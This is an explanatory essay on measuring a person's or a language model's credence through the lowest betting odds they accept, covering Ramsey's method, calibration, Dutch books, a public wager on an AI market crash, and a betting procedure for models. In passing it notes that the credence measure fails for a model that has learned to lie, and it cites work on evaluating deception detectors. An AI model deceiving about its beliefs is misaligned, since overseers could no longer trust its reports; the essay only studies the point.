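# Measuring an AI system's credences by the lowest betting odds it accepts

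## Credences, odds and language models

A credence is the degree to which an agent believes a claim, on a scale from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). Most everyday beliefs lie in between. In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a person's credence by offering them bets on the claim and finding the lowest odds they would take. Researchers have recently begun offering such bets to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

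Suppose Anna wants to return a book on a Sunday and thinks the town library is open. She has seen people in there on Sundays, though not recently, and opening hours change. If asked, she would say she is about 80 per cent sure, which is a credence of 0.8. The number describes Anna's confidence, so it would be 0.8 even if the library had closed for good last month. A credence is also different from an opinion about chances. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who believes with credence 0.99 that Paris is in France. This person believes it very strongly, but need not believe that there is a 99 per cent chance of it.

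Now a friend offers Anna a bet on the library. Odds of *b* to 1 mean that the bet wins *b* units if the claim is true and loses 1 unit if it is false. At 2 to 1, with euros as the unit, Anna stands to win two euros and to lose one. Odds can also be smaller than 1: at 0.1 to 1 she would risk a euro to win ten cents. To judge such an offer she can work out its expected value, which means multiplying each result by its probability and adding up. With her own credence as the probability, the sum is

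0.8 × *b* − 0.2 × 1.

Anna's expected gain is 1.40 euros at 2 to 1, zero at 0.25 to 1 and minus 0.12 euros at 0.1 to 1. If Anna cares only about euros, she should take the bet at any odds above 0.25 to 1 and refuse it at any odds below.

Economists and philosophers use the word utility for how much an outcome is worth to the agent, which rarely depends only on the amount of money or points. If the euro in Anna's pocket is her bus fare home, losing it would hurt more than winning another would please her, and she may well refuse odds of 0.5 to 1 even though her credence is still 0.8. Standard decision theory therefore replaces euros with utilities in the sum and calls the result expected utility. An agent may refuse a bet because its credence is low or because it dislikes the possible loss, and the refusal alone does not show which.

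### What a language model produces

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and a model's vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them. The network first gives each token a score, *x*, and a formula then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*ₖ = exp(*x*ₖ / *T*) / Σᵢ exp(*x*ᵢ / *T*).

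*T* is the temperature, a setting outside the network. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, with each piece's length proportional to its token's probability. So two runs on the same prompt can give different answers, and any change in the earlier text can shift the probabilities of everything after it.

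The temperature can change the probabilities considerably. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.75 and "No" 0.25 at a temperature of 1. The same scores yield 0.90 and 0.10 at a temperature of 0.5, and about 0.63 and 0.37 at a temperature of 2. Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens before the draw. The usual method, top-p sampling, keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7 and a temperature of 1, the model in this example would always answer "Yes".

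Developers build language models in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In post-training, developers adjust it further, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer.

### Three readings of confidence

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) sorts the techniques for measuring a model's confidence into three groups, and uses the example of whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. The simplest technique is to ask the model for a number. If it prints "75%", that is its stated probability. A researcher can also ask "Who directed *Fight Club*?" a hundred times and count the answers. Ninety-five answers of "Fincher" suggest a confidence of about 95 per cent, while 40 of "Fincher", 35 of "Coppola" and 25 of "Tarantino" suggest about 40 per cent. The third technique is to ask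 the model whether the claim is true or false and read off the probability of the token "True" before any answer is sampled.

People choose a technique partly based on the model. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses token probabilities for ordinary models and stated probabilities for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The two measurements may differ. A stated probability is generated text, so *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats it as an observable channel separate from the token probabilities.

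Keeling and Street defend three claims about credences in language models. Their semantic claim is that scientists who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally. Their metaphysical claim is that such credences plausibly exist, but that the evidence is inconclusive. For instance, researchers can train a small separate network to predict from a model's internal activity, better than chance, whether a statement is true. This shows that the model carries some information about truth, but not that it stores that information as claims paired with degrees of confidence. Their epistemic claim is the most damaging in practice. It holds that even if models have credences, the numbers scientists report may be generally wrong, because the techniques may not measure those credences.

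A model that states a probability of "75%" might have stated "90%" on another run. Its training also taught it to imitate how people write, and people write things like "I'm 90 per cent sure" for reasons of their own. Counting answers over many runs reduces the randomness, but the count then depends on the temperature and the cut-off, as the "Yes" and "No" example shows, and neither setting is part of what the model has learned. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1 with no cut-off, because these settings reproduce the probabilities the model learned in training. That removes the distortion, but they still see no positive account of why the spread of answers should reveal a credence. Aboulalaâ notes that several frontier models now reject any sampling settings except the defaults, so this remedy is not always available.

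Token probabilities avoid the draw but face a different objection. Credences attach to propositions, the claims that words express, while token probabilities attach to the words themselves. A probability of 0.7 for "Yes" is an estimate of how likely that word is to come next in the text. Turning that estimate into a degree of belief in a claim about a film requires a further rule.

### Credence and calibration

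A probability can be useful without being anyone's credence. A source of probabilities is calibrated when 80 per cent of the claims to which it gives 80 per cent turn out true, and so on for other percentages. Checking calibration differs from measuring a credence. If only half of the claims about opening hours that Anna holds with credence 0.8 are true, she is overconfident, but her credence in each is still 0.8, and an instrument that returned 0.5 would have measured it wrongly.

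Forecasts can also be calibrated without reflecting what the forecaster believes. A forecaster who announces a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning, in a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, is perfectly calibrated whatever she thinks about tomorrow. Keeling and Street quote a 2022 remark by Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a language model could achieve calibration by imitating a calibrated person. Keeling and Street take researchers' worry about this possibility as a sign that the researchers mean their talk of credences literally and think they are measuring something inside the model.

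Pre-training pushes a language model towards calibration about which token comes next. Aboulalaâ stresses that this calibration entails nothing about whether the resulting assertion is true. Post-training then tends to spoil even the calibration on tokens, because rewarding preferred answers concentrates probability on them without making them correspondingly more accurate.

### Defining a credence from the model's own probabilities

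Hofweber and colleagues try to supply the missing rule. Their starting point, which they name the Minimal Assent Connection, is the probability that "yes" follows the question "Is it the case that *p*?". Taken alone this sets the credence too low, since a model can also agree with "sure" or "indeed". So they add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting. The total is still too low, because some probability goes to replies that dodge the question, such as a statement that an AI model cannot address the issue. They therefore add up the ways of dissenting too, and define the credence as a ratio:

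credence in *p* = assent / (assent + dissent).

If a model gives assent a probability of 0.6 and dissent 0.2, with the remaining 0.2 on evasions, its credence is 0.75. The definition does not require a model's credences in a claim and in its negation to add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues regard that as a demand of rationality, which a model may fail to meet. If it does, its credences are incoherent, meaning that they do not obey the laws of probability.

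Keeling and Street consider essentially the same ratio and reject it, because "probably" and "unsure" express an attitude to the claim without being assent or dissent. Nobody has a principled way to combine a 70 per cent probability of "Yes" with a 12 per cent probability of "probably". Hofweber and colleagues leave such phrases out on purpose. They want to be able to check whether a model's "I am certain" matches its credence, which they could not do if the phrase had already been used to calculate that credence. This is a fair reason, but it can leave the figure dependent on a very small part of what the model would actually write. A model that puts 0.03 on assent, 0.01 on dissent and nearly all the rest on "probably" also comes out at 0.75.

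The other objection seems to me harder to meet. "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" ask the same thing, but models can give them different probabilities. Fixing one wording in the definition settles which probability to use, but not whether it is the right one.

Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge two limits to their ratio. It captures only what a model's answers reveal, so it fails for a model that has learned to lie. It also presupposes that the model has beliefs. On their view, a false belief is defective simply because it is false, unlike a daydream, but the internal states of a purely pre-trained model are judged by whether they fit the training text, not by whether they are true. Such a model therefore generally has no beliefs on this view, though post-training that rewards truthfulness may give it some.

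### Belief as what predicts behaviour

Choices are another source of evidence, which none of these techniques uses. Keeling and Street distinguish mentalists, who take a credence to be a real psychological state that helps cause what an agent does, from behaviourists, who take it to be a construct that an observer derives from the agent's preferences. They remark that if scientists had the behaviourist notion in mind, they would cite consistent choices as evidence.

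Interpretationism, a view associated with the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, also starts from behaviour but takes the resulting beliefs to be real. As Lederman and Mahowald (2024) state the view in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions exactly when the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They judge an explanation by its accuracy, the range of circumstances in which it makes predictions, and how easily those predictions can be derived. "The apple fell because it wanted to" fails because we have no independent way to know when an apple wants to fall. "She bought coffee because she wanted some" is much better because it predicts that she will not want a fifth cup and may well want one tomorrow. On this view, a system does not need to be conscious to have beliefs, and it can have them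 despite occasional contradictions, but a model that contradicted itself on every subject would have none.

Bets are a natural way for an interpretationist to measure credences. The terms of a bet specify what the agent stands to gain and lose, so if the agent cares about those stakes, its credence is the main thing left to infer. An observer can also check whether the agent's choices fit a given credence. If Anna's credence is 0.8 and she cares only about euros, she will accept a bet at 0.3 to 1 and refuse one at 0.2 to 1. The same credence should also guide choices that do not look like bets. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) point out that a bet at 4 to 1, an instruction to act whenever the probability exceeds 20 per cent, and a rule that treats a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm all call for the same decision from an agent that maximises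 expected value. They treat belief as a single hidden number behind many such responses, and report that this number predicts the responses well in the most capable models.

The earlier difficulties also apply to betting. A model's acceptance of a bet is generated text too, and it varies with the wording of the offer and with random sampling. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that models' beliefs are less stable than those of people or animals, and that models readily start playing a role when given a description of a situation. The odds a model accepts may then reflect the credence of the character it is playing rather than its own.

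*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares the model to an actor, whose willingness to betray his friends on stage tells us nothing about what he believes or how he will behave at home. Hattiangadi and Schoubye go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), arguing that models lack the intentions that would give their words literal meaning. If they are right, a model that prints "I accept" has not accepted a bet. Others worry that interpretationism attributes beliefs too readily. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), some versions might imply that thermometers have beliefs.

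Experimenters can test the comparison with the actor by changing the scene, because the comparison predicts that choices in one scene will not carry over to another. But no betting record could refute the argument about meaning. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything. Such a sceptic can still use the bets, treating the resulting number as a summary of the model's choices and the word "credence" as convenient shorthand.

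## How the lowest acceptable odds yield a credence

Ramsey described his method in "Truth and Probability", an essay he wrote in 1926 and never finished. It came out in 1931, a year after he died at 26. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019), few people discussed it until after the statistician Leonard Savage published *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954.

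In part of the essay, Ramsey argued against the economist John Maynard Keynes, who held that a body of evidence supports a hypothesis to some objective degree, and that people can perceive this degree by intuition. Ramsey replied that he did not perceive any such degree, and he suspected that other people didn't either, since they so rarely agreed about what it was. He wanted to treat probabilities as degrees of a particular person's belief, so he needed a way to measure them. He rejected strength of feeling as the measure because people feel almost nothing about the things they take most for granted. Instead, he described the degree of a belief as, roughly, how far the person is prepared to act on it.

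Frank Ramsey wrote that the long-established way to measure a person's belief is to propose a bet and "see what are the lowest odds which he will accept". He thought this method was "fundamentally sound" but inexact and not general enough.

### From odds to a number

The sum that Anna did for the library bet works for any credence *c*. As long as the units measure exactly what the agent cares about, an agent that maximises expected value accepts a bet at *b* to 1 when

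*c* × *b* ≥ 1 − *c*.

The left side shrinks as the odds fall. At the lowest acceptable odds, *b*\*, the two sides are equal, so *c* × *b*\* = 1 − *c*. Moving both terms with *c* to the left gives *c* × (1 + *b*\*) = 1, and therefore

*c* = 1 / (1 + *b*\*).

| Lowest acceptable odds | Calculation | Implied credence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 1 / 5 | 20% |
| 2 to 1 | 1 / 3 | 33% |
| 1 to 1 | 1 / 2 | 50% |
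| 0.25 to 1 | 1 / 1.25 | 80% |

Lower acceptable odds indicate higher confidence. Any finite odds above zero correspond to a credence strictly between 0 and 1.

An experimenter usually has to make several offers to estimate *b*\*, because each answer sets only a lower or an upper limit on the credence. If Anna accepts a bet at 0.3 to 1, her credence is at least 1/1.3, or 77 per cent. If she then refuses one at 0.2 to 1, it is at most 1/1.2, or 83 per cent.

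Philosophers often express the same bet as the price of a ticket that pays one euro if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. With a credence of 0.8, Anna should pay up to 80 cents for it. At that price she risks 80 cents to gain 20, which is the same as odds of 0.25 to 1. The highest price she will pay, in euros, is her implied credence, with no conversion needed. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an online textbook, compares the procedure to weighing a lump of iron on a balance. The one-euro prize corresponds to the standard kilogram, and the balance point corresponds to the price at which the person is indifferent between buying and selling the ticket.

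### An offer is not a lowest price

The formula requires the lowest odds an agent would accept, but people often propose much higher odds in public. For example, Remmelt (2025) offered a bet in *Who wants to bet me $25k at 1:7 odds*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 8 April 2025. He would pay the other party $3,125 if the AI market did not crash within a year, and receive $25,000 if it did.

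Remmelt was risking $3,125 to win $25,000, which is 8 to 1. A bet at those odds breaks even at a probability of 1/9, or 11.1 per cent. In the thread, however, Remmelt described the odds as 1 to 7 and said they implied a 12.5 per cent chance of a crash. The figures differ because he set his stake at one eighth of $25,000, as if $25,000 were the whole pot, when it was only the other side's contribution. To bet at 7 to 1 against $25,000, he would have had to put up about $3,571.

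Neither percentage was his credence. When another user asked why he was offering such poor odds, he answered that he wanted to profit from the bet. He thought a crash was much more likely than 12.5 per cent. He had elsewhere guessed 40 per cent for that year, though without precise criteria in mind, and he said he would lower that figure if a few specific measures decided what counted as a crash. If his credence was 40 per cent, his expected gain was 0.4 × $25,000 − 0.6 × $3,125, or $8,125. His lowest acceptable odds would have been 1.5 to 1, at which he could have staked up to $16,667. Applying Ramsey's formula to the published offer would give a credence of 11.1 per cent, little more than a quarter of his own estimate. The offer shows only that he found 8 to 1 acceptable, which means his credence was at least 11.1 per cent.

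Remmelt found a taker in Marcus Abramovitch, an experienced trader and forecaster. On 8 May, *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* (Remmelt and Abramovitch, 2025) announced a wager of $5,000 from Remmelt against $25,000 from Abramovitch on a crash by the end of 2026. These odds of 5 to 1 have a break-even probability of 16.7 per cent. Remmelt now put his chance of winning at roughly a quarter, while Abramovitch put it at about 4 per cent. With a credence of 25 per cent, Remmelt should have accepted any odds of 3 to 1 or higher. With a credence of 4 per cent, Abramovitch should have been willing to give any odds up to 24 to 1. Both men would have expected to gain at any odds between those two, and at 5 to 1 Remmelt expected to make $2,500 and Abramovitch $3,800. Bargaining determines where the odds settle within such a range, so the break-even probability of the agreed odds need not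 match either party's credence.

The wager also shows that betting odds measure a person's credence only in the exact terms of the bet. The two men defined a crash as at least two of three events: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI in 2025 or 2026, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic in either year, and data centre revenue below $8.5 billion at Nvidia in any quarter before the end of 2026. Remmelt thought that a crash would most plausibly hit investment, while customers might largely keep up their subscriptions, but he accepted the revenue criteria as a compromise. His odds therefore reflect his credence that those criteria would be met, which could be well below his credence in what he would call a crash.

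Eleven days after the announcement, he cut his estimate to one in eight. This turned his expected profit into an expected loss of $1,250, but he stood by the bet. A commenter on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* later pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had both already passed the revenue thresholds for 2025 and 2026, so Remmelt could no longer win. Abramovitch agreed and said he had asked for payment.

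Experimenters can avoid the bargaining by setting the odds themselves and asking only for a yes or no. The agent must also believe that refusing will not bring a better offer, or it will hold out for one, as Remmelt did.

### Other reasons to take or refuse a bet

Even an honest answer about the lowest acceptable odds can give the wrong credence. Ramsey named several causes. The first is the diminishing value of money, which means that an extra hundred euros matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed that the value of a fortune grows with its logarithm, so doubling a fortune always adds the same value.

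*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has an exercise about someone who follows Bernoulli's rule, owns a single pound and has a credence of 0.5 in rain tomorrow. This person should refuse to pay 40 pence for a ticket that pays a pound if it rains, even though its expected payoff is 50 pence. Buying it would leave them with either £1.60 or 60 pence, with equal probability, and in Bernoulli's units the gain is 0.47 while the loss is 0.51. The highest acceptable price is about 38 pence, so the betting method would return a credence of 0.38. If the same person had £1,000, the highest acceptable price would be 49.99 pence and the error would almost disappear.

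That is a reason to keep stakes small, but people may not think hard about small stakes. When a reader asked what advantage the crash wager had over one of $50 against $250, Abramovitch replied that small bets allow cheap signalling and that larger amounts force people to be at least a little more serious. Another reader objected that seriousness depends on the size of the bet relative to a person's income and resources. This seems right, and it makes the problem harder, because stakes that are large relative to someone's resources distort the odds.

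The method can also overstate a credence. In another of the textbook's exercises, a traveller needs £1.70 for the bus, has only £1.50, and will otherwise have to walk for 50 minutes in the rain. A stranger offers to take the £1.50, toss a coin, and hand back £1.70 on heads and nothing on tails. The traveller has good reason to accept, since £1.50 will not buy a ticket. But the traveller is risking £1.50 to win 20 pence, at odds of about 0.13 to 1. From those odds, the formula gives a credence of at least 88 per cent that a fair coin will land heads.

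Money can also be worth more if the claim is true than if it is false. Remmelt regarded his wager as a hedge. He planned to give any winnings to organisers who would resist the AI companies once a crash had weakened them, and he presumably thought money would do the most good then. If a dollar after a crash were worth twice as much to him as a dollar without one, odds of 5 to 1 in dollars would be 10 to 1 in value, and he would break even at a credence of 9 per cent instead of 16.7 per cent.

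Ramsey's next cause was a special eagerness or reluctance to bet. Some people enjoy the excitement and others dislike it, whatever they think of the claim. A person may also want "to make a book", that is, to put together a set of bets that pays off whatever happens, and may accept a bet that looks poor in isolation because it completes the set. Ramsey compared separating such motives from belief to separating two forces that act together.

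Finally, the offer may change the opinion it is supposed to measure. Ramsey compared this to measuring an electric field by introducing a charge, which is not always possible because the new charge can rearrange the charges that produce the field. If a stranger outside the library offers Anna generous odds that it is open, she may start to wonder whether he has already tried the door. For some claims, accepting the bet determines whether the claim is true. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a person who is nearly certain that he will not buy any bets today. He should not pay even ten pence for a ticket that pays a pound if he buys no bets today, because buying the ticket would make the claim false.

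The textbook concludes that the betting interpretation is indefensible, meaning the view that having a credence of 0.8 simply is being willing to pay 80 pence for such a ticket. These examples count heavily against that definition. They count less against using bets to measure credences, because a measurement can be useful as long as we know what distorts it and can correct for the distortion.

### Measuring values before beliefs

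Ramsey corrected the method by replacing money with the agent's own values. A person's choice between gambles depends on both values and credences, and the experimenter knows neither. Ramsey avoided circularity by finding one credence that an experimenter can identify before putting a number on any value.

He assumed that people choose the option they expect to satisfy their desires best, given their beliefs. He admitted that psychologists had abandoned this theory, but thought it close enough to the truth for the cases that concerned him. He also imagined an experimenter with "the power of the Almighty", who could offer someone any possible course of the world and convince them that the offer was real. His procedure has four steps.

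The first step is to find a proposition whose truth does not matter to the person. Ramsey called such a proposition ethically neutral, though the term has nothing to do with morality. A proposition is ethically neutral for Anna if, whatever else happens, she is indifferent to whether it is true. An example might be the proposition that the serial number on a stranger's banknote is even.

The second step is to check that Anna's credence that the number is even is 1/2. The experimenter offers her two gambles. The first gives her a holiday if the number is even and nothing if it is odd, and the second reverses these outcomes. Anna would rather have the holiday than nothing, so she would prefer the first gamble if she thought "even" more likely and the second if she thought "odd" more likely. If she has no preference, her credence must be 1/2. The test works however much or little she values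 the holiday.

**3. Build a scale of values.** The experimenter assigns 100 to the holiday and 0 to nothing. These numbers are arbitrary, like 0 and 100 degrees for the freezing and boiling points of water. The experimenter then looks for something that Anna finds exactly as good as the banknote gamble between the holiday and nothing. If this is a concert ticket, its value must be 50, the average of 100 and 0. Something as good as an even gamble between the ticket and nothing has a value of 25, and something as good as an even gamble between prizes valued at 25 and 50 has a value of 37.5. By continuing to halve the gaps, the experimenter can place any prize on the scale as precisely as necessary.

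Ramsey's formal version compares differences in value between outcomes. Suppose Anna is indifferent between "A if *n*, D if not" and "B if *n*, C if not", where A, B, C and D are outcomes and *n* is the neutral proposition. Both gambles give their outcomes equal weight, so A and D together are worth as much as B and C together, and A therefore exceeds B by as much as C exceeds D. Ramsey listed eight axioms for a person's preferences. One requires preferences to be transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Another requires that between any two outcomes there is a third whose value lies exactly halfway. If the preferences satisfy all eight, a numerical scale of utilities represents them, and only its zero point and unit can be chosen freely.

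**4. Read off the credence.** Let *p* now be any claim the experimenter wants to ask about, such as that Anna's local football club will win on Saturday. The experimenter looks for three outcomes, with utilities α, β and γ, such that Anna finds α for certain exactly as good as a gamble that gives β if *p* is true and γ if it is false. For someone who maximises expected utility, this means that

α = *c* × β + (1 − *c*) × γ,

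and solving for *c* gives

*c* = (α − γ) / (β − γ).

Suppose a dinner worth 40 to Anna is exactly as good to her as a gamble that gives her 100 if the club wins and 0 if it does not. Her credence that the club will win is then (40 − 0)/(100 − 0), or 0.4. The arbitrary choices in step 3 do not affect this result. If the experimenter doubles every value and adds 10, the three numbers become 90, 210 and 10, and the ratio is 80/200, again 0.4.

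The ratio is the same betting formula, with utilities in place of money. When Anna gives up a guaranteed 40 for the gamble, she risks 40 to gain 60. Those odds are 1.5 to 1, so the formula gives 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4.

At this last step *p* no longer has to be neutral. Anna may be a passionate supporter of the club, in which case winning the holiday on the day of a victory is better for her than winning it on the day of a defeat. Ramsey dealt with this in a footnote by requiring that the outcome worth β include the truth of *p* and the outcome worth γ include its falsity. So 100 has to be the value of "holiday and victory" together, and 0 the value of "no holiday and defeat". Counting money after a crash as a different outcome from money without a crash would handle Remmelt's hedge in the same way.

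### What the construction leaves open

Ramsey's construction completely removes the problem of diminishing value if the person meets its assumptions. It deals less well with a taste or distaste for gambling, because its last step compares a guaranteed outcome with a gamble. Suppose Anna dislikes gambling for its own sake and would exchange the gamble on the football match for a guaranteed prize worth only 30. The ratio then gives 0.3, although her credence is still 0.4. The assumption that she maximises expected utility rules this case out, but it does not show that real people behave that way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers have hardly tested Ramsey's axioms, mainly because most of them think Savage's later work superseded his theorem.

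An offer can change the opinion it is meant to measure, and this problem becomes worse when the experimenter claims to be able to bring about any course of the world. Someone who believed that claim would have to revise many other beliefs as well. Every measurement disturbs its object a little, as a cold thermometer slightly cools a hot liquid, but critics say that this disturbance would be too large to ignore. Ramsey noticed the problem when he discussed ordinary bets but did not return to it for his own procedure. In practice an experimenter would offer modest prizes and not claim to be omnipotent. That reduces the disturbance, but it also means that the experimenter cannot offer many outcomes.

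The idea of a neutral proposition has also drawn criticism. Ramsey gave no argument that every person has even one. The proposition must not matter to the person in any circumstances, and even a banknote's serial number would matter to Anna if she had entered a lottery based on it. Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* offers a representation theorem intended to do without such propositions. In practice, a nearly neutral proposition is probably enough, since a slight interest in the serial number would shift the scale only slightly.

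### A measurement without a bet

Ramsey also describes a choice that reveals a credence when nobody has proposed a bet. He imagines himself at a crossroads, inclined to think that one of the two roads is right. He sets off along it and sees someone far away across the fields whom he could ask. Whether he goes over depends on how much trouble the walk would be, how bad it would be to arrive at the wrong place, and how confident he is in his road. The more confident he is, the shorter the distance he will go to check.

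Let *r* be the value of reaching the right destination and *w* the value of reaching the wrong one. Let *f*(*d*) be the trouble of walking a distance *d* to ask. If the stranger is certain to know the way, asking yields *r* − *f*(*d*). Carrying on without asking yields *c* × *r* + (1 − *c*) × *w*, where *c* is his credence that he is on the right road. At the greatest distance he would be willing to walk, the two are equal, and so

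*c* = 1 − *f*(*d*) / (*r* − *w*).

Suppose the right destination is worth 100 and the wrong one 0. A traveller who would go to at most 20 units of trouble to ask has a credence of 0.8, and one who would go to at most 5 has a credence of 0.95.

The traveller's choice doesn't involve the excitement of gambling or an offer that might arouse suspicion. It still depends on his values, so an experimenter would have to build the scale of utilities first. The calculation also assumes that the stranger knows the way and will tell the truth. A traveller who doubts this will walk less far, which makes him look more confident than he is. Ramsey thought everyday life is full of such choices. Going to the station, for instance, amounts to a bet that a train will run.

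### Bets that lose whatever happens

Ramsey's main purpose in the essay was to show that the laws of probability are a logic of partial belief. They forbid certain combinations of credences, just as ordinary logic forbids believing both a claim and its negation. Ramsey remarked that a cunning opponent could make a book against anyone whose credences broke these laws, meaning a set of bets on which that person would lose money overall whatever happened. Philosophers now call this a Dutch book.

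The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes an agent with a credence of 0.51 in a claim and also 0.51 in its negation. By these credences, 51 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true, and also for one that pays a dollar if it is false, so the agent will pay up to that much for each. A bookmaker sells it both tickets for a total of $1.02. Exactly one ticket will win, so the agent gets back one dollar and loses two cents whether or not the claim is true.

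An agent whose credences obey the laws of probability and that values bets by their expected payoff will never accept a set of bets that loses in every possible case. It accepts a bet only if the expected gain is zero or more. The expected gain on a set of bets is the sum of the expected gains on each bet, so any set the agent accepts also has an expected gain of zero or more. A set that loses in every possible case has a negative expected gain, so the agent would refuse at least one of its bets.

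Now suppose the agent will pay at most 49 cents for each ticket. Its implied credences add up to 0.98, which also breaks the laws of probability, but the bookmaker cannot exploit this by selling it tickets. If the agent bought both tickets at 49 cents each, it would pay 98 cents for a guaranteed dollar, and it would decline any higher price.

To make the agent lose, the bookmaker has to reverse the direction of the bets, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains for the general case. If the agent must also sell tickets at its own prices, it sells both for a total of 98 cents and later has to pay out a dollar. The standard betting interpretation includes this obligation because it treats a single number as both the agent's highest buying price and its lowest selling price.

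Ramsey's question about the lowest acceptable odds involves no such obligation. Selling a ticket on a claim for 49 cents is equivalent to buying a ticket on the negation for 51 cents, because either way the agent gains 49 cents if the claim is false and loses 51 cents if it is true. But this agent has already refused to pay more than 49 cents for a ticket on the negation, so it will not sell at 49 cents if it is free to choose.

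If the product of the agent's lowest acceptable odds on a claim and on its negation is below 1, the two implied credences add up to more than 1 and a bookmaker can exploit the agent. For example, prices of 51 cents on each side correspond to odds of about 0.96 to 1, with a product of 0.92. Prices of 49 cents correspond to odds of about 1.04 to 1, with a product of 1.08, so the agent is safe.

It is disputed how much the certain loss proves about the agent's beliefs. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes that an imaginary Dutchman might exploit people with incoherent credences, but an equally imaginary Frenchman might reward them, and nobody would conclude from the reward that incoherent credences are rational. To rescue the argument, the textbook imagines a counterpart with the same credences who cares only about money and always maximises expected utility. Whether beliefs are rational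 should not depend on what their owner wants, so if the counterpart's beliefs are defective, the original agent's are too. On this reading, the loss is a sign that the credences are faulty, whether or not the agent ever meets a bookmaker.

Implied credences that add up to more than 1 suggest incoherence or an appetite for gambling, but a total below 1 has more innocent explanations. An agent with coherent credences of 0.5 and 0.5 may offer only 49 cents on each side because it slightly dislikes betting, or it may have too little evidence to name a single price at which it would both buy and sell. Such an agent can still miss a certain profit. If a bookmaker offers the two tickets at 49.5 cents each, an agent that judges them one at a time turns both down and forgoes one cent.

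## Putting the bet to a language model

People are hard to test with Ramsey's question because they remember earlier offers. Someone who has refused a bet at 2 to 1 may hold out for 3 to 1, or refuse again to be consistent. A language model normally starts each conversation with no memory of the last one, so an experimenter can offer it the same bet hundreds of times without earlier offers affecting its answer.

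### The procedure

Most of the following steps guard against one of the defects that Ramsey and later writers found in ordinary bets.

1. Write down the claim together with the rule for settling it. "It rained in Vienna on 3 May 2019" leaves room for argument about drizzle. "The Austrian weather service recorded at least one millimetre of rain at its main Vienna station on 3 May 2019" does not. Choosing a past event also ensures that accepting the bet cannot make the claim true or false.

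2. State in points what the model would win and lose, and say that declining leaves its score unchanged. This deals with the diminishing value of money, since the instructions can say that every point counts the same. It helps only if the model cares about points, which is a separate question.

3. Fix a ladder of odds in advance, such as 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 to 1, and ask only whether the model accepts or declines. The instructions should say that the odds come from a fixed list and that declining will not bring a better offer. The model then has no reason to bargain, and less reason to suspect that generous odds come from someone who knows the answer.

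4. Make each offer in a new conversation, and repeat it, say, 20 times. The model cannot see its other bets, so it cannot accept a poor one to complete a profitable set.

5. Vary the order and the wording. Half of the prompts might mention the possible loss before the possible gain, and half might put "decline" before "accept". Ramsey did not have to worry about this, but a model may favour whichever option comes first.

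6. Offer bets against the claim on the same ladder, and add up the two implied credences. A total above or below 1 may be a sign that the model likes or dislikes betting for its own sake.

The fourth step matters even when the model sees only one bet at a time. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. The piece of reasoning a model was continuing accounted for about half of the variation in its answers to a given case. If accepting a bet depends as strongly on the preceding reasoning, 20 answers that follow the same reasoning give an experimenter about as much information as two answers from separate conversations.

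When each offer starts a new conversation, the result is an average over the different lines of thought the model might follow. To measure the model's credence partway through a particular conversation, the experimenter has to make each offer at the end of a separate copy of that conversation.

### Finding the lowest odds when answers vary

Suppose an experimenter offers a model the bet on rain in Vienna 20 times at each of four odds. The counts in this example are invented.

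| Odds | Times accepted, out of 20 | Credence at which the bet breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 67% |
| 1 to 1 | 5 | 50% |
| 2 to 1 | 15 | 33% |
| 4 to 1 | 19 | 20% |

The lowest odds the model ever accepted are 0.5 to 1, which imply a credence of 0.67, but it accepted those odds only once in 20 tries. It would be equally reasonable to use the highest odds it ever declined, 4 to 1, and conclude that its credence is at most 0.20, though that figure also rests on a single answer.

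Experimenters met the same difficulty with people in the 1940s. Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* describes how the statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychologist Philip Nogee offered ten Harvard students and five National Guardsmen small gambles on poker dice, in which they could win various sums or lose five cents. Mosteller and Nogee told the subjects the odds of winning and wanted to find out how much they valued money, which reversed Ramsey's problem of measuring belief. They needed to know when a subject was indifferent between playing and not playing, but people asked to accept or decline a gamble don't answer "indifferent".

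Mosteller and Nogee took their solution from the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone, who had noticed that people comparing the brightness of two lights do not always give the same answer. Thurstone counted a light as brighter if the person chose it more than half the time. Mosteller and Nogee likewise called a subject indifferent to a gamble if he accepted it half the time. One student's choices were so erratic that they could not draw a curve for him.

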